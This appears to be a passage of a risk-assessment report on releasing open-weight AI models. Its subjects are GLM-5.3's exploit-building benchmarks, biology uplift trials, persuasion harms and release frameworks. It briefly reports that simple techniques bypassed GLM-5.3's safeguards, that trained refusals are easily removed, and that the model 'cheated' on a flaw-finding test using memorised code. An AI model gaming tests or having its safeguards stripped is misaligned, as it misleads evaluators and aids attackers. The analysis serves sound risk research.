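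Epoch AI's data do not fit that result well. Its cyber index places GLM-5.3 just below GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI judged to be much worse than Mythos Preview at developing exploits. One possible explanation is that GLM-5.3 is unusually strong on ExploitBench. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that it did less well than Western models on other security tests. GLM-5.3 can therefore fairly be called equal to Mythos Preview on one benchmark, but it is probably weaker at hacking in general. It is not equal to Mythos 5, the later version, which scored 24 points higher in Z.ai's own comparison.

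### Finding flaws and completing attacks

GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known flaws, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. The two models are far apart on ExploitBench, so CyberGym probably no longer distinguishes between the best models. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai also tested the model on real software with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security firms including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. They counted 2,436 verified flaws in 269 projects, some of them in Android, Windows and macOS. SC Media reports that 1,097 were of medium to high severity and that some were about 40 years old. The total is weak evidence of marginal risk without a count for GLM-5.2 on the same projects, or a record of how many flaws the owners have since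 fixed.

The security company Irregular found a reason to be careful with such results when it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code memorised in training. A model can easily spot a planted flaw by comparing the program with the memorised original, but this would not reveal a flaw that was already in the original, so a test of this kind overstates how well the model finds new flaws. Memory could still help a criminal whose victim runs an old version of a program, if the model has memorised the repaired code.

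Irregular also ran the test closest to a real intrusion, which used 13 scenarios based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 had to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. It completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it used its first foothold to reach internal services, worked across several machines and wrote its own tools to extract the target data. Completing a scenario at least once is a low bar, and a success rate per attempt would be more useful for estimating harm. But a single success still matters, because a criminal with a private copy can also keep trying as long as the failures don't alert the victim.

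### Who had an interest in the results

All of these testers had something to gain or defend. Z.ai has been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 and planned a second listing in Shanghai, according to CAISI, so high scores help it with investors as well as customers. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to restricted products like Mythos and argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and evidence that an open model is dangerous supports its decision to restrict Mythos. Anthropic had also worked with ExploitBench's creators to measure Mythos Preview. CAISI is part of the US government and was assessing a Chinese product. Irregular is a security company, and alarming results help demand for security testing. Japan's institute, a government body, has the least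 obvious stake.

Commercial interests also play a part in the wider debate. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours caution, with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who wants more American open models and whose company sells the chips that people would run them on.

These interests are a weak reason to doubt the ExploitBench scores. The benchmark's software runs each exploit to see whether it works, and organisations with opposing interests got results between 52% and 61%. The interests matter more for the conclusions people draw from the scores. Z.ai and Anthropic agree that the model is very capable, but each interprets this in a way that suits its own business.

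### Added risk against different baselines

Differences in test scores can misrepresent marginal risk when they compare GLM-5.3 with models that the attackers in question may not be able to use. GLM-5.3 scored 31 percentage points above GLM-5.2 and 20 above Opus 4.8 in the Japanese test, but 24 below Mythos 5 in Z.ai's test. Treating that last difference as marginal risk would imply that releasing GLM-5.3 reduced risk.

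Suppose, with invented figures, that small groups exploiting software flaws cause $100 million of harm a year when GLM-5.2 is the best model they can get, and would cause $160 million if they all had GLM-5.3 or an equally useful closed model.

| What attackers could use without the release | Baseline harm per year | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 only | $100 million | $60 million |
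| GLM-5.2, plus closed models whose safeguards stop 90% of groups | $106 million | $54 million |
| GLM-5.2, plus closed models whose safeguards stop 30% of groups | $142 million | $18 million |
| GLM-5.2, plus restricted Mythos, which 1% of groups obtain through theft or an insider | $100.6 million | $59.4 million |

Good safeguards and tight restrictions both bring the answer close to the first row, because attackers who can't use the closed model fall back on GLM-5.2. Access to Mythos was tightly restricted. In late June the US government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for roughly 100 vetted American organisations, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques usually bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards but never those of the Claude models. That points to the second row rather than the third, although Anthropic was testing its own products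 and a patient attacker would try more than simple techniques.

Z.ai's real alternative in August was to continue its partner programme. Criminals would then have had no access to GLM-5.3 unless somebody leaked it, so the added harm from the release is again about $60 million a year in this example.

Two corrections reduce the figure. GLM-5.2 may be too weak a baseline, because Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in July and CAISI scored it at 32% on ExploitBench, 8 points above GLM-5.2. If people could already download Kimi K3 when Z.ai released the GLM-5.3 weights, the release added less risk. The effect of GLM-5.3 may also have been brief. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 68 days after GLM-5.3 if Z.ai kept exactly to its two weeks. If Kimi K3.1 Pro fully replaces GLM-5.3, and Moonshot would have published it anyway, the $60 million estimate falls to about $11 million.

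The second correction is less certain than the first. Moonshot said it had reduced the offensive abilities of its model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and UK AISI has not tested how well that model builds exploits, the task at which GLM-5.3 stands out. Moonshot may also have found it easier to publish because Z.ai had done so first.

### The 2024 verdict rechecked

Kapoor and colleagues judged in February 2024 that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection. They assumed that defenders would have better access to the best tools and invest in them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically.

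The first assumption now holds only for some defenders. Mythos 5 is stronger than GLM-5.3, and the organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing can use it on their own code. A small software company outside that programme can download GLM-5.3, but so can a criminal, and a closed service may refuse the company's legitimate requests. The second assumption has held better for companies that repair their own products than for the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

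The third looks weakest. GLM-5.2 did not reach the top tier on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while a model released about ten weeks later reached it on eight. Epoch AI's Firefox attacks show that this ability extends to at least one complete, current browser. These results make it hard to call the underlying abilities stable, though they don't prove that attackers are succeeding more often.

There are two further reasons not to apply the old verdict to GLM-5.3. That verdict covered finding flaws, but the model card reports that GLM-5.3 improved most over GLM-5.2 at exploiting them. The verdict also relied partly on the observation that a closed model would answer the same question. Most of the closed models in *CyberDualEval* refused every risky request, so keeping weights private now withholds help that attackers could previously get from a closed model.

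The "low" rating for this threat is therefore out of date. "Moderate" better describes the marginal risk because of the measured gain in ability, though how much harm that gain has caused is unknown.

### A month with no visible disaster

In the best-known case for staying calm, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on 6 October that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made people fear Mythos, that its weights had been public for more than a month, and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. According to Blanco, his view at that date was that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to the model. Lambert went further and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April. He expected more incidents, but an acceleration in risk rather than a step change.

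In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) quotes the predictions he had in mind. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster", and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had expected "chaos". Anthropic had written that the fallout from the spread of such models "could be severe". On 17 August, three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned about open-weight models with near-leading cyber skills.

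A month with no public reports linking GLM-5.3 to serious attacks is good evidence that the release didn't cause a very large number of them, but almost no evidence against a moderate rise. Suppose the release had caused five serious attacks by then, and each had a 5% chance of being publicly linked to the model. The chance that none would be linked to it is 77%. With 100 such attacks, it would be 0.6%.

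The 5% is invented, but the true figure is probably low. OpenAI could say that its own models had caused the Hugging Face breach, whereas Z.ai can't see how private copies of its model are used. Investigators can rarely tell from an exploit alone what wrote it, so they would need other evidence, such as a seized server, a leaked conversation between gang members, records from a company that hosted the model, or instructions that a careless attacker left behind. 日本時事新聞 mentions one reported case in which attackers used a hijacked cloud system to run an open-weight model that it doesn't name. Many intrusions also go undiscovered for more than a month.

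Even firmly attributing an attack to GLM-5.3 would not show whether the release added to the harm. If a gang used GLM-5.3 but could have carried out the attack just as well with GLM-5.2, the release made no difference to the harm, even though the model helped the gang.

Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the damage could be hard to see. Criminals already have brokers who sell access to networks, markets for malicious software and ways to move money, and no single task limits most of them. Saxe expects private AI agents to help with many tasks at once, so that a few people could supervise teams of agents through a whole intrusion. This would look like familiar gangs getting more done. If Saxe is right, we should not expect a spectacular first "GLM attack", though this is a prediction and was made about GLM-5.2, not GLM-5.3.

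Lambert's claim about April has a separate weakness. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview had nearly five months to find and fix flaws before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. That work may partly explain why September was quiet, so the quiet doesn't show that a leak in April, with no head start for defenders, would have gone the same way.

The two sides were also arguing about different things, so both could be right in October even if one was wrong by the following spring. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the release significantly increased the abilities available to malicious actors, and the tests support this. Lambert was writing about harm to society, for which there was little evidence either way.

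### October's wave of flaws

In the second half of October, researchers and companies disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to call the month "Black October". The best known were PHP2Shell and flaws in GitLab, a platform for storing and sharing code. Reports of hacks also rose, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had a major security incident at the end of the month. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, a podcast with Florian Brand on 25 October, Lambert (2026) asked whether the two of them had been wrong.

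In a written answer on 30 October, Lambert still largely stood by his argument but said he was "nervous about it" and noted that he was not a security expert. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for what he now saw as an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software, and he gave more credit to people who had described a new period of instability. He said the chaos had so far been confined to those who run large digital products. He took reports of overstretched incident responders as a sign that the system was working, and pointed out that an exploit like the Firefox one is a single step in a longer attack.

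Whether October is evidence against him depends on which events one counts. A disclosed flaw is often a success for defenders, since somebody found it and told the people who could fix it. The disclosures could come from Glasswing, Z.ai's partners, other closed models or people working without AI. Their timing doesn't show where they came from either. Under the usual 90-day convention, a flaw that a researcher reported in mid-July, when nobody outside Z.ai had the weights of GLM-5.3, would become public in mid-October.

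Attacks are closer to what matters, but reported hacks can also rise because of better detection or more press attention. Lambert himself considers cryptocurrency a poor indicator because the industry has a long history of thefts.

The harm caused by this release is narrower still, because it includes only damage from attacks that would have failed or never happened if Z.ai had kept the weights private. No published account of the October wave separates out that damage, so the wave should change an estimate of GLM-5.3's marginal risk only slightly.

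It does make one route to harm more plausible. Every disclosure comes with a fix or soon leads to one, and attackers can use GLM-5.3 against users who have not yet installed the fix. A wave of flaws found entirely by defenders could therefore make the model more useful to criminals for a few weeks, especially against organisations that are slow to update.

### The six steps for GLM-5.3

| Step | Finding | Confidence | What would change it |
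|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat identification | Criminals or small groups can use GLM-5.3 to find flaws and build working exploits at low cost | High | Repeated failure on private tests with unfamiliar software |
| 2. Existing risk | Such groups already exploited flaws, and could already use GLM-5.2 and perhaps Kimi K3 | High that the risk existed, low on its size | A consistent count of successful attacks from before August 2026 |
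| 3. Existing defences | Updates, browser protections and monitoring stop many attacks, but organisations that update slowly stay exposed | Medium | Tests of GLM-5.3 on networks where people respond to the attack |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | A large gain in exploit-building over GLM-5.2, with no measurement of added harm | High on ability, low on harm | Attacks traced to GLM-5.3 that fail when testers repeat them with GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 |
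| 5. Ease of defending | Owners can repair software, but volunteers and small organisations do so slowly | Medium | A large rise or fall in the share of reported flaws fixed and installed within weeks |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Marginal risk is moderate, and may have lasted only until Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared | Low | Exploit-building tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro, or a year of loss data that shows no rise among slow updaters |

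## Harms with little incident data

A year of data on breach and ransomware losses could confirm or overturn the "moderate" rating for GLM-5.3, but a year of records may contain no incidents of some other kinds of misuse.

An assessor has much less information about biological attacks or mass persuasion campaigns than about ransomware. Ransomware is common, and it leaves payment records, insurance claims and survey answers. Murray and colleagues needed such data to put ranges on their four factors. Companies also know which defences help against ransomware, and they can repair their systems after an attack.

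| | Ransomware | Biological attack | Mass persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past incidents | Many each year | A handful in decades, none on the scale people fear most | Many campaigns, but few identifiable victims |
| Loss data | Insurance claims, payments, surveys | Natural pandemics as a rough guide | No agreed unit of loss |
| Known defences | Backups, updates, login checks | Controls on materials, disease surveillance, vaccines | Moderation, account removal, opposing messages |
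| Repair | Restore the machines and fix the flaw | Slow, and impossible for the dead | Uncertain, since nobody can restore an earlier opinion |

Even the data on cyberattacks rarely show what AI contributed. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) recommends that AI companies and threat analysts build a shared database linking AI misuse to malicious activity. To study biological risks, researchers have mostly turned to experiments with human participants.

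### From written plans to laboratory trials

The two comparisons from early 2024 tested whether the much weaker models of that time helped people plan an attack more than the internet alone did. RAND divided people playing attackers into 15 cells and gave some of the cells a language model as well as the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the difference in the viability of their plans was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Average accuracy on a 10-point scale was 0.88 points higher for biologists with access to the model and 0.25 points higher for students with access, but neither difference was statistically significant.

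*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) later found large gains on computer-based biology tasks. The study gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests. With mid-2025 models, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison, though the models alone often did better than the novices using them. Only part of the study was randomised, and participants knew whether they had a model. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, so closed models at the time were a fairly permissive baseline for comparison with open-weight models.

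Laboratory work gave a different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 77 could use the internet and the best models from three companies, without safety filters, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The staff who judged the participants' work didn't know who had used a model. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks that together represented the work of making a virus.

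Four of the model users succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the others (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Model users tended to do better on other measures. On one core task, 68.8% of model users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059), and a larger share of model users completed 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

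Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the difficulty of learning hands-on skills from text only partly explained the trial's result. One core task required a decision at the computer before the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 model users as getting that decision right, but only 12 finished the task, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable approach, and 41% of those 29 succeeded. The models had frequently given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so the trial is weak evidence about what a current model could do for a novice.

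### How developers have used such evidence

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-weight models, excludes biological weapons from its threat model because making them requires specialised equipment. It adds that testing for this risk is not a primary concern for a medium-sized open-weight model. This is an assumption, and biosecurity researchers dispute a related one, that inexperience is a reliable defence against misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

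Gupta and colleagues had 527 people with limited relevant education write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, including 139 people in biology. Some used only public tools, some had a model from the start, and others used one to revise an earlier plan. Experts rated the plans without knowing which had involved the model. Before collecting data, Amazon decided that an improvement would count as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the rating scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

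Only the radiological plans met this standard. After Amazon retrained the model and updated its content filter, the model's radiological plans no longer met it. Neither fix would be reliable for a model with published weights.

The standard is also badly suited to rare disasters. Its threshold, 10% of the range, is 10 percentage points on a probability scale. The experts' lowest average estimate of the chance that a model-assisted biological plan would cause mass casualties was 2.6%, so even a rise from zero to that level would have counted as immaterial.

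The open-weight developer Reflection reports a much smaller trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Twenty people without a science education had five hours to write a laboratory plan, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the median was zero in both groups, and one person's score of 56 accounted for about 85% of the Kimi K3 total.

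Kimi K3 was a sensible baseline, because people could already download it. Reflection acknowledges that the trial was not statistically significant and treats it as one input among several. The other inputs include four knowledge tests, on which Beam ranked first, tied for third, and eighth twice among 13 models. But Reflection also concludes that neither model gives novices material help, and that Beam's marginal contribution is "immaterial". The trial had no internet-only group, so it couldn't measure uplift from either model. It also couldn't rule out occasional success, because if ten out of ten people fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%.

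### Why "no significant difference" is not "no added risk"

When a result isn't statistically significant, the data are compatible with no effect but may also be compatible with a large one. In the laboratory trial, the confidence interval for the effect of models on the success rate runs from a three-quarters reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. If two more model users had finished, their group would have had the higher success rate.

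Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, it would have needed roughly 320 people per group, about four times as many as it had.

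When a possible loss is very large, an increase in its probability can matter even if it is far too small for any trial to detect. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people a year attempt a biological attack that would cost $1 trillion, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. If publishing a model raises each person's chance to 1.1 in 10,000, it adds $100 million a year, over four times the $23.5 million from the earlier worked example of cyberattacks. A trial with 75 people per group would almost certainly produce no successes. Researchers would need about 16 million people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

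Real trials avoid this problem by measuring easier tasks, but somebody then has to estimate how success at those tasks affects the chance of an attack. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including forecasters with good records, biosecurity experts and virologists, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median fell to 0.2% after respondents learned the trial's results. It rose to 0.7% when they imagined a repeat in which 25% of model users and 5% of the others succeeded.

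If an outbreak costs $1 trillion, the difference between an annual probability of 0.3% and one of 0.7% is $4 billion a year in expected losses. That figure is very uncertain, because the middle half of the original forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The respondents had also expected 27% of model users to complete the laboratory tasks, about five times the actual rate.

The trials also provide little evidence about trained attackers. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI could help experts from neighbouring fields fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists would mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. A small gain for someone already close to succeeding may matter more than a large gain for a beginner. One of the laboratory trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), says that trials with expert teams will be much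 harder to run. The organiser proposes laboratory trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. This proposal doesn't work for published weights, because it assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem.

### Estimating risk without counting incidents

Reactor accidents are too rare for nuclear engineers to estimate their risk by counting them, so engineers use fault trees, which start with the accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Fault trees have the same structure as Schneier's attack trees, but engineers assign a probability to each failure, often from records of how pumps, valves and other parts behave.

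A laboratory trial could help estimate the probability of one step in a fault tree for an attack. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting the materials, a 2% chance of making the weapon and a 20% chance of using it successfully, for an overall chance of 0.04%. If a model doubles the chance of making the weapon, the overall chance doubles to 0.08%. If it doubles all three, the overall chance rises eightfold to 0.32%. A trial that tests one step would miss most of that increase. The tree may also leave out the route an attacker prefers, because attackers, unlike equipment such as pumps, choose their methods.

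Detailed scenarios, like those the Frontier Model Forum recommends for cyberattacks, don't need probabilities. They can't show how likely an attack is, but they can help analysts find a cheap defence, such as better checks by companies that sell sensitive materials.

A bound gives the highest or lowest value that the evidence allows, instead of a single estimate. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, as saying that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Bounds partly address this problem. A large enough trial could show that a model is unlikely to more than double novices' success rate at a given task, though it couldn't show that the model is safe in every respect.

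A developer can turn such a bound into a rule by setting a precautionary limit. For example, it might decide not to publish weights unless a trial rules out a doubling of novices' success. The 2025 laboratory trial would fail that test, because its interval extends to 2.62. The same data would pass under a rule that blocks a release only when a trial finds a significant increase.

Critics of precaution object that a terrible enough scenario can justify any restriction. If a disaster would cost $1,000 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance of it carries an expected cost of $1 billion, and nobody can prove that the chance is lower. The same reasoning could justify banning biology textbooks, or even requiring a model's release, since the model might help somebody develop a vaccine against the next pandemic.

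The objection is a good reason to reject scenarios that consist only of a frightening outcome and a made-up probability. A defender of precaution can reply that a scenario should count only if it specifies the attacker and each step, shows what the model adds to existing tools, and states what evidence would weaken it. Claims about the dangers of withholding a model should meet the same requirements. The biological scenario meets these requirements reasonably well. Researchers have measured some of its steps, and forecasters lowered their estimates when a trial found less uplift than they expected. The scenario justifies larger trials and caution about an irreversible release, but not a ban on every model that knows some biology.

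### Harm spread over many people

Fraud and persuasion can do serious damage without a single large incident. If a model helps scammers take an average of $1 more a year from each of 250 million adults, the added loss is $250 million a year, more than twice the $102 million baseline in Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario. Many victims of small frauds never report them, and an assessor who counts only major cases would miss most of the loss.

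Fraud losses can be measured in money, but with persuasion it is hard to say what counts as an attempt, a success or damage. One campaign may produce a million messages, most of which have no effect, and a person who changes their mind after reading one may have done so for good reasons. If a campaign reached 10 million voters and changed the votes of 0.2% of them, those 20,000 votes would be enough to decide a close election, but nobody could prove that the campaign had changed any particular person's vote. An experiment would need nearly a million people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift that small from an even split.

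For these harms, an assessor can start with the population instead of the attack:

added harm = people reached × average change per person × cost of that change

Surveys of random samples can estimate fraud losses that victims don't report, and experiments can measure how much a message changes opinions. The baseline has to include similar messages written by people and older models. Opposing campaigns may use the same model and cancel out some of each other's effect on votes, while leaving people less willing to trust anything they read. Counting only changed votes would miss that loss of trust.

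## From a risk estimate to a release decision

An assessor may have a dollar range for ransomware losses and only a rough bound for biological attacks, but the developer still has to decide whether to publish the weights. Security teams usually choose among four responses to a risk: avoid it, reduce it, transfer part of the cost, or accept it. A developer can choose any of these before release, but has very limited scope for any of them afterwards.

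### The four responses once weights are public

| Response | Developer of a closed model | Developer of published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Can withdraw the model | Can only decline to publish the next one |
| Reduce | Can patch the model, monitor use, tighten filters and ban accounts | Can publish a safer version, which attackers can ignore |
| Transfer | Can agree terms with known customers and insure against its own losses | Can insure against its own losses, but has no contract with most victims |
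| Accept | Can reconsider if losses grow | Cannot reconsider, and accepts the risk mostly on behalf of strangers |

The developer of a closed model can disable it after release and restore it later. In June 2026, a US order restricted foreign access to Mythos and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to the Atlantic Council. A similar order about GLM-5.3 could have shut down Z.ai's own service, but every downloaded copy would have kept working.

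The developer of a closed model can also fix a weakness for every user at once, while a fix to an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to install it. Refusals trained into an open-weight model are still there when people download it, but UK AISI describes them as "often easily reversible" by anyone who has the weights.

Risk transfer works only between identifiable parties. Under the European Union's code of practice, a company becomes the provider of a modified model if it significantly changes the model's capabilities or risks. This rule can move legal duties to a business, but hardly to an anonymous gang. In their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, say it is an open question who is responsible when someone modifies a published model to do harm.

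Accepting risk means something different for an open-weight release, because the developer gains users and attention while third parties bear the risk. A public body could decide on behalf of those third parties. Zhang notes that US and British government bodies have recognised restricting release as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear mechanism for using it.

### What a developer can do before and around release

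The most durable measure is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. Concordia AI and Z.ai cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted malicious fine-tuning far better than models patched after training, with no loss on unrelated tasks. However, a user can still supply the missing information through a web search or a document.

Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* suggests that much dangerous biological knowledge rests on specific laboratory findings, which a model learns from particular documents. Hacking depends more on general programming skill, which a developer cannot filter out without ruining the product. Moonshot said it had reduced the offensive abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model matched Mythos 5 on UK AISI's simulated networks.

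Attempts to make the weights harder to modify have done worse. They aim to make removing a safeguard cost nearly as much as retraining the model. Concordia AI and Z.ai report that researchers have broken leading "unlearning" methods, which try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Tests can also overstate the durability of these defences. A newer approach puts selected abilities in separate modules that the developer withholds at release, but researchers have demonstrated it only in small models. For now, an assessor should assume that such measures reduce the risk only slightly.

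Staged access gives a developer control over a model until its weights are published. The developer can start with vetted defenders, move to a monitored public service, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. *Beyond the Binary* also proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety. Thinking Machines adds a stage in which customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers. This allows more misuse than ordinary access, but the company can still monitor customers and cut them off. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a commercial reason to recommend it. It has not yet specified what evidence should justify moving to the next stage. Once the weights are published, the lasting value of staging is whatever people learned or repaired beforehand. Z.ai allowed two weeks for this with GLM-5.3, which left little time for repairs.

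Hosting services can limit casual access after release. Tech Policy Press argues that users would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run the model on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. A developer could ask these companies to remove versions modified for abuse. But Concordia AI and Z.ai warn that use restrictions often disappear when people upload modified copies, and a host in another country may ignore the request.

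Governments could impose limits on hosts instead of relying on agreements. Lawfare describes reports that the Trump administration is considering an order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations have warned against broad restrictions on open models. A rule based on a model's country of origin would also be poorly targeted, since it would cover harmless models and could take tools like GLM-5.2 away from defenders.

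Preparing defenders is the only measure that does not depend on controlling the model. A patched server resists the same attack whether the attacker uses GLM-5.3, a stolen copy of Mythos or no AI at all. However, a shortage of people to write and install patches limits how much defenders can prepare, and that shortage was already severe in Project Glasswing.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

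Concordia AI and Z.ai started from a general framework for advanced AI and looked for steps that assume a developer keeps control after release. They kept its six stages and changed what happens in each:

1. Risk identification covers misuse and accidents that publishing weights makes worse. It leaves out loss of human control over AI, because the two organisations found no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk.
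2. Risk thresholds consist of "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings.
3. Risk analysis includes malicious fine-tuning and comparison with existing models, repeated after any material change to the model.
4. Risk evaluation places the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. Risk mitigation concentrates on measures that work before release or survive it.
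6. Risk governance extends duties to hosting services and to companies that adapt the model.

Four dimensions determine where the thresholds lie. The deployment environment covers where people run the model and under what rules. The threat source is whoever or whatever could trigger harm, including a professional team that removes the model's refusals and shares the modified version with ordinary users. Enabling capability is what the model can do after a well-resourced user has modified it. Societal resilience is how well society can withstand the harm and recover. A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed society's resilience.

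Under this framework, the same model could be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable next year, after defenders have made repairs. That is sensible, but the dimensions have no units and there is no formula for combining them, so a developer that wants to publish can always take an optimistic view of resilience.

The framework sets stricter triggers for open-weight models than for closed ones. In an invented example, a developer might require extra safeguards for a closed model that scores 60% on a hacking test, but require them for an open-weight model at 45%, because attackers can improve the open-weight model after release and nobody can supervise its use. Concordia AI and Z.ai do not specify how large the difference should be.

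A separate rule applies to a release that exceeds the best closed models. It calls for the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. The monitoring would have to rely mostly on indirect signs, such as abuse of similar closed models or modified copies on public websites. The threshold for this rule rises as closed models improve. If the best closed model scores 65 on a dangerous skill, an open-weight model that scores 70 gets the strictest treatment. Once closed models reach 95, another open-weight model that scores 70 could qualify for light checks, even though it can do the same things. Only the red lines would prevent the standard from loosening in this way.

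The zones then determine the form of release. In the green zone, a developer may publish the weights in full if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously modified copies. In the yellow zone, the developer stages or restricts access. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If the developer discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, it can only help others respond.

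Z.ai publishes models of this kind, and three of the framework's eight listed contributors work there. The company benefits if its own practice becomes the accepted standard. The framework presents the GLM-5.3 release as an example of staged access but does not assign the model to a zone. It places full publication in the green zone, so Z.ai would have to argue that modified copies of a model that can build browser exploits pose a broadly acceptable risk. The stricter triggers go against Z.ai's commercial interest if it applies them. Outsiders could check whether it does by asking Z.ai to publish a zone and its reasons before the next release.

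### When marginal risk is small but absolute risk is high

Suppose the models already released cause 148 units of harm a year and a new one would raise the total to 150. The increase is small, but the total may be far more than society would tolerate.

A 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gives a definition of marginal risk that covers "the additional risks and benefits" of open weights compared with closed models or other technologies, as quoted by the policy group TechFreedom (2024). SIIA (2024), a software industry association, describes the report as recommending a marginal-risk framework. Under that approach, only the 2 units count against the new model, not the other 148.

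TechFreedom criticised NIST for leaving this analysis out of the first draft of its guidance. The second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), is voluntary and limits its scope to marginal risk. It recommends comparing a model with the tools attackers already have and leaving a margin of safety, which should be larger when the harm is more severe or less certain. It also warns that developers can do very little to undo a release. If the true figure could easily be 20 units rather than the estimated 2, a developer following this advice might delay the release.

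Meta's policy leads to a different answer. Its 2025 version treated a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Since April 2026, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has rated a model as high risk if it could "substantially contribute" to one, meaning it would be a material factor. The outcome must still be "net new", but Meta defines this as something people could not achieve with existing tools but without general-purpose AI. The baseline therefore excludes other companies' models, so a model that adds little beyond them can still be high risk.

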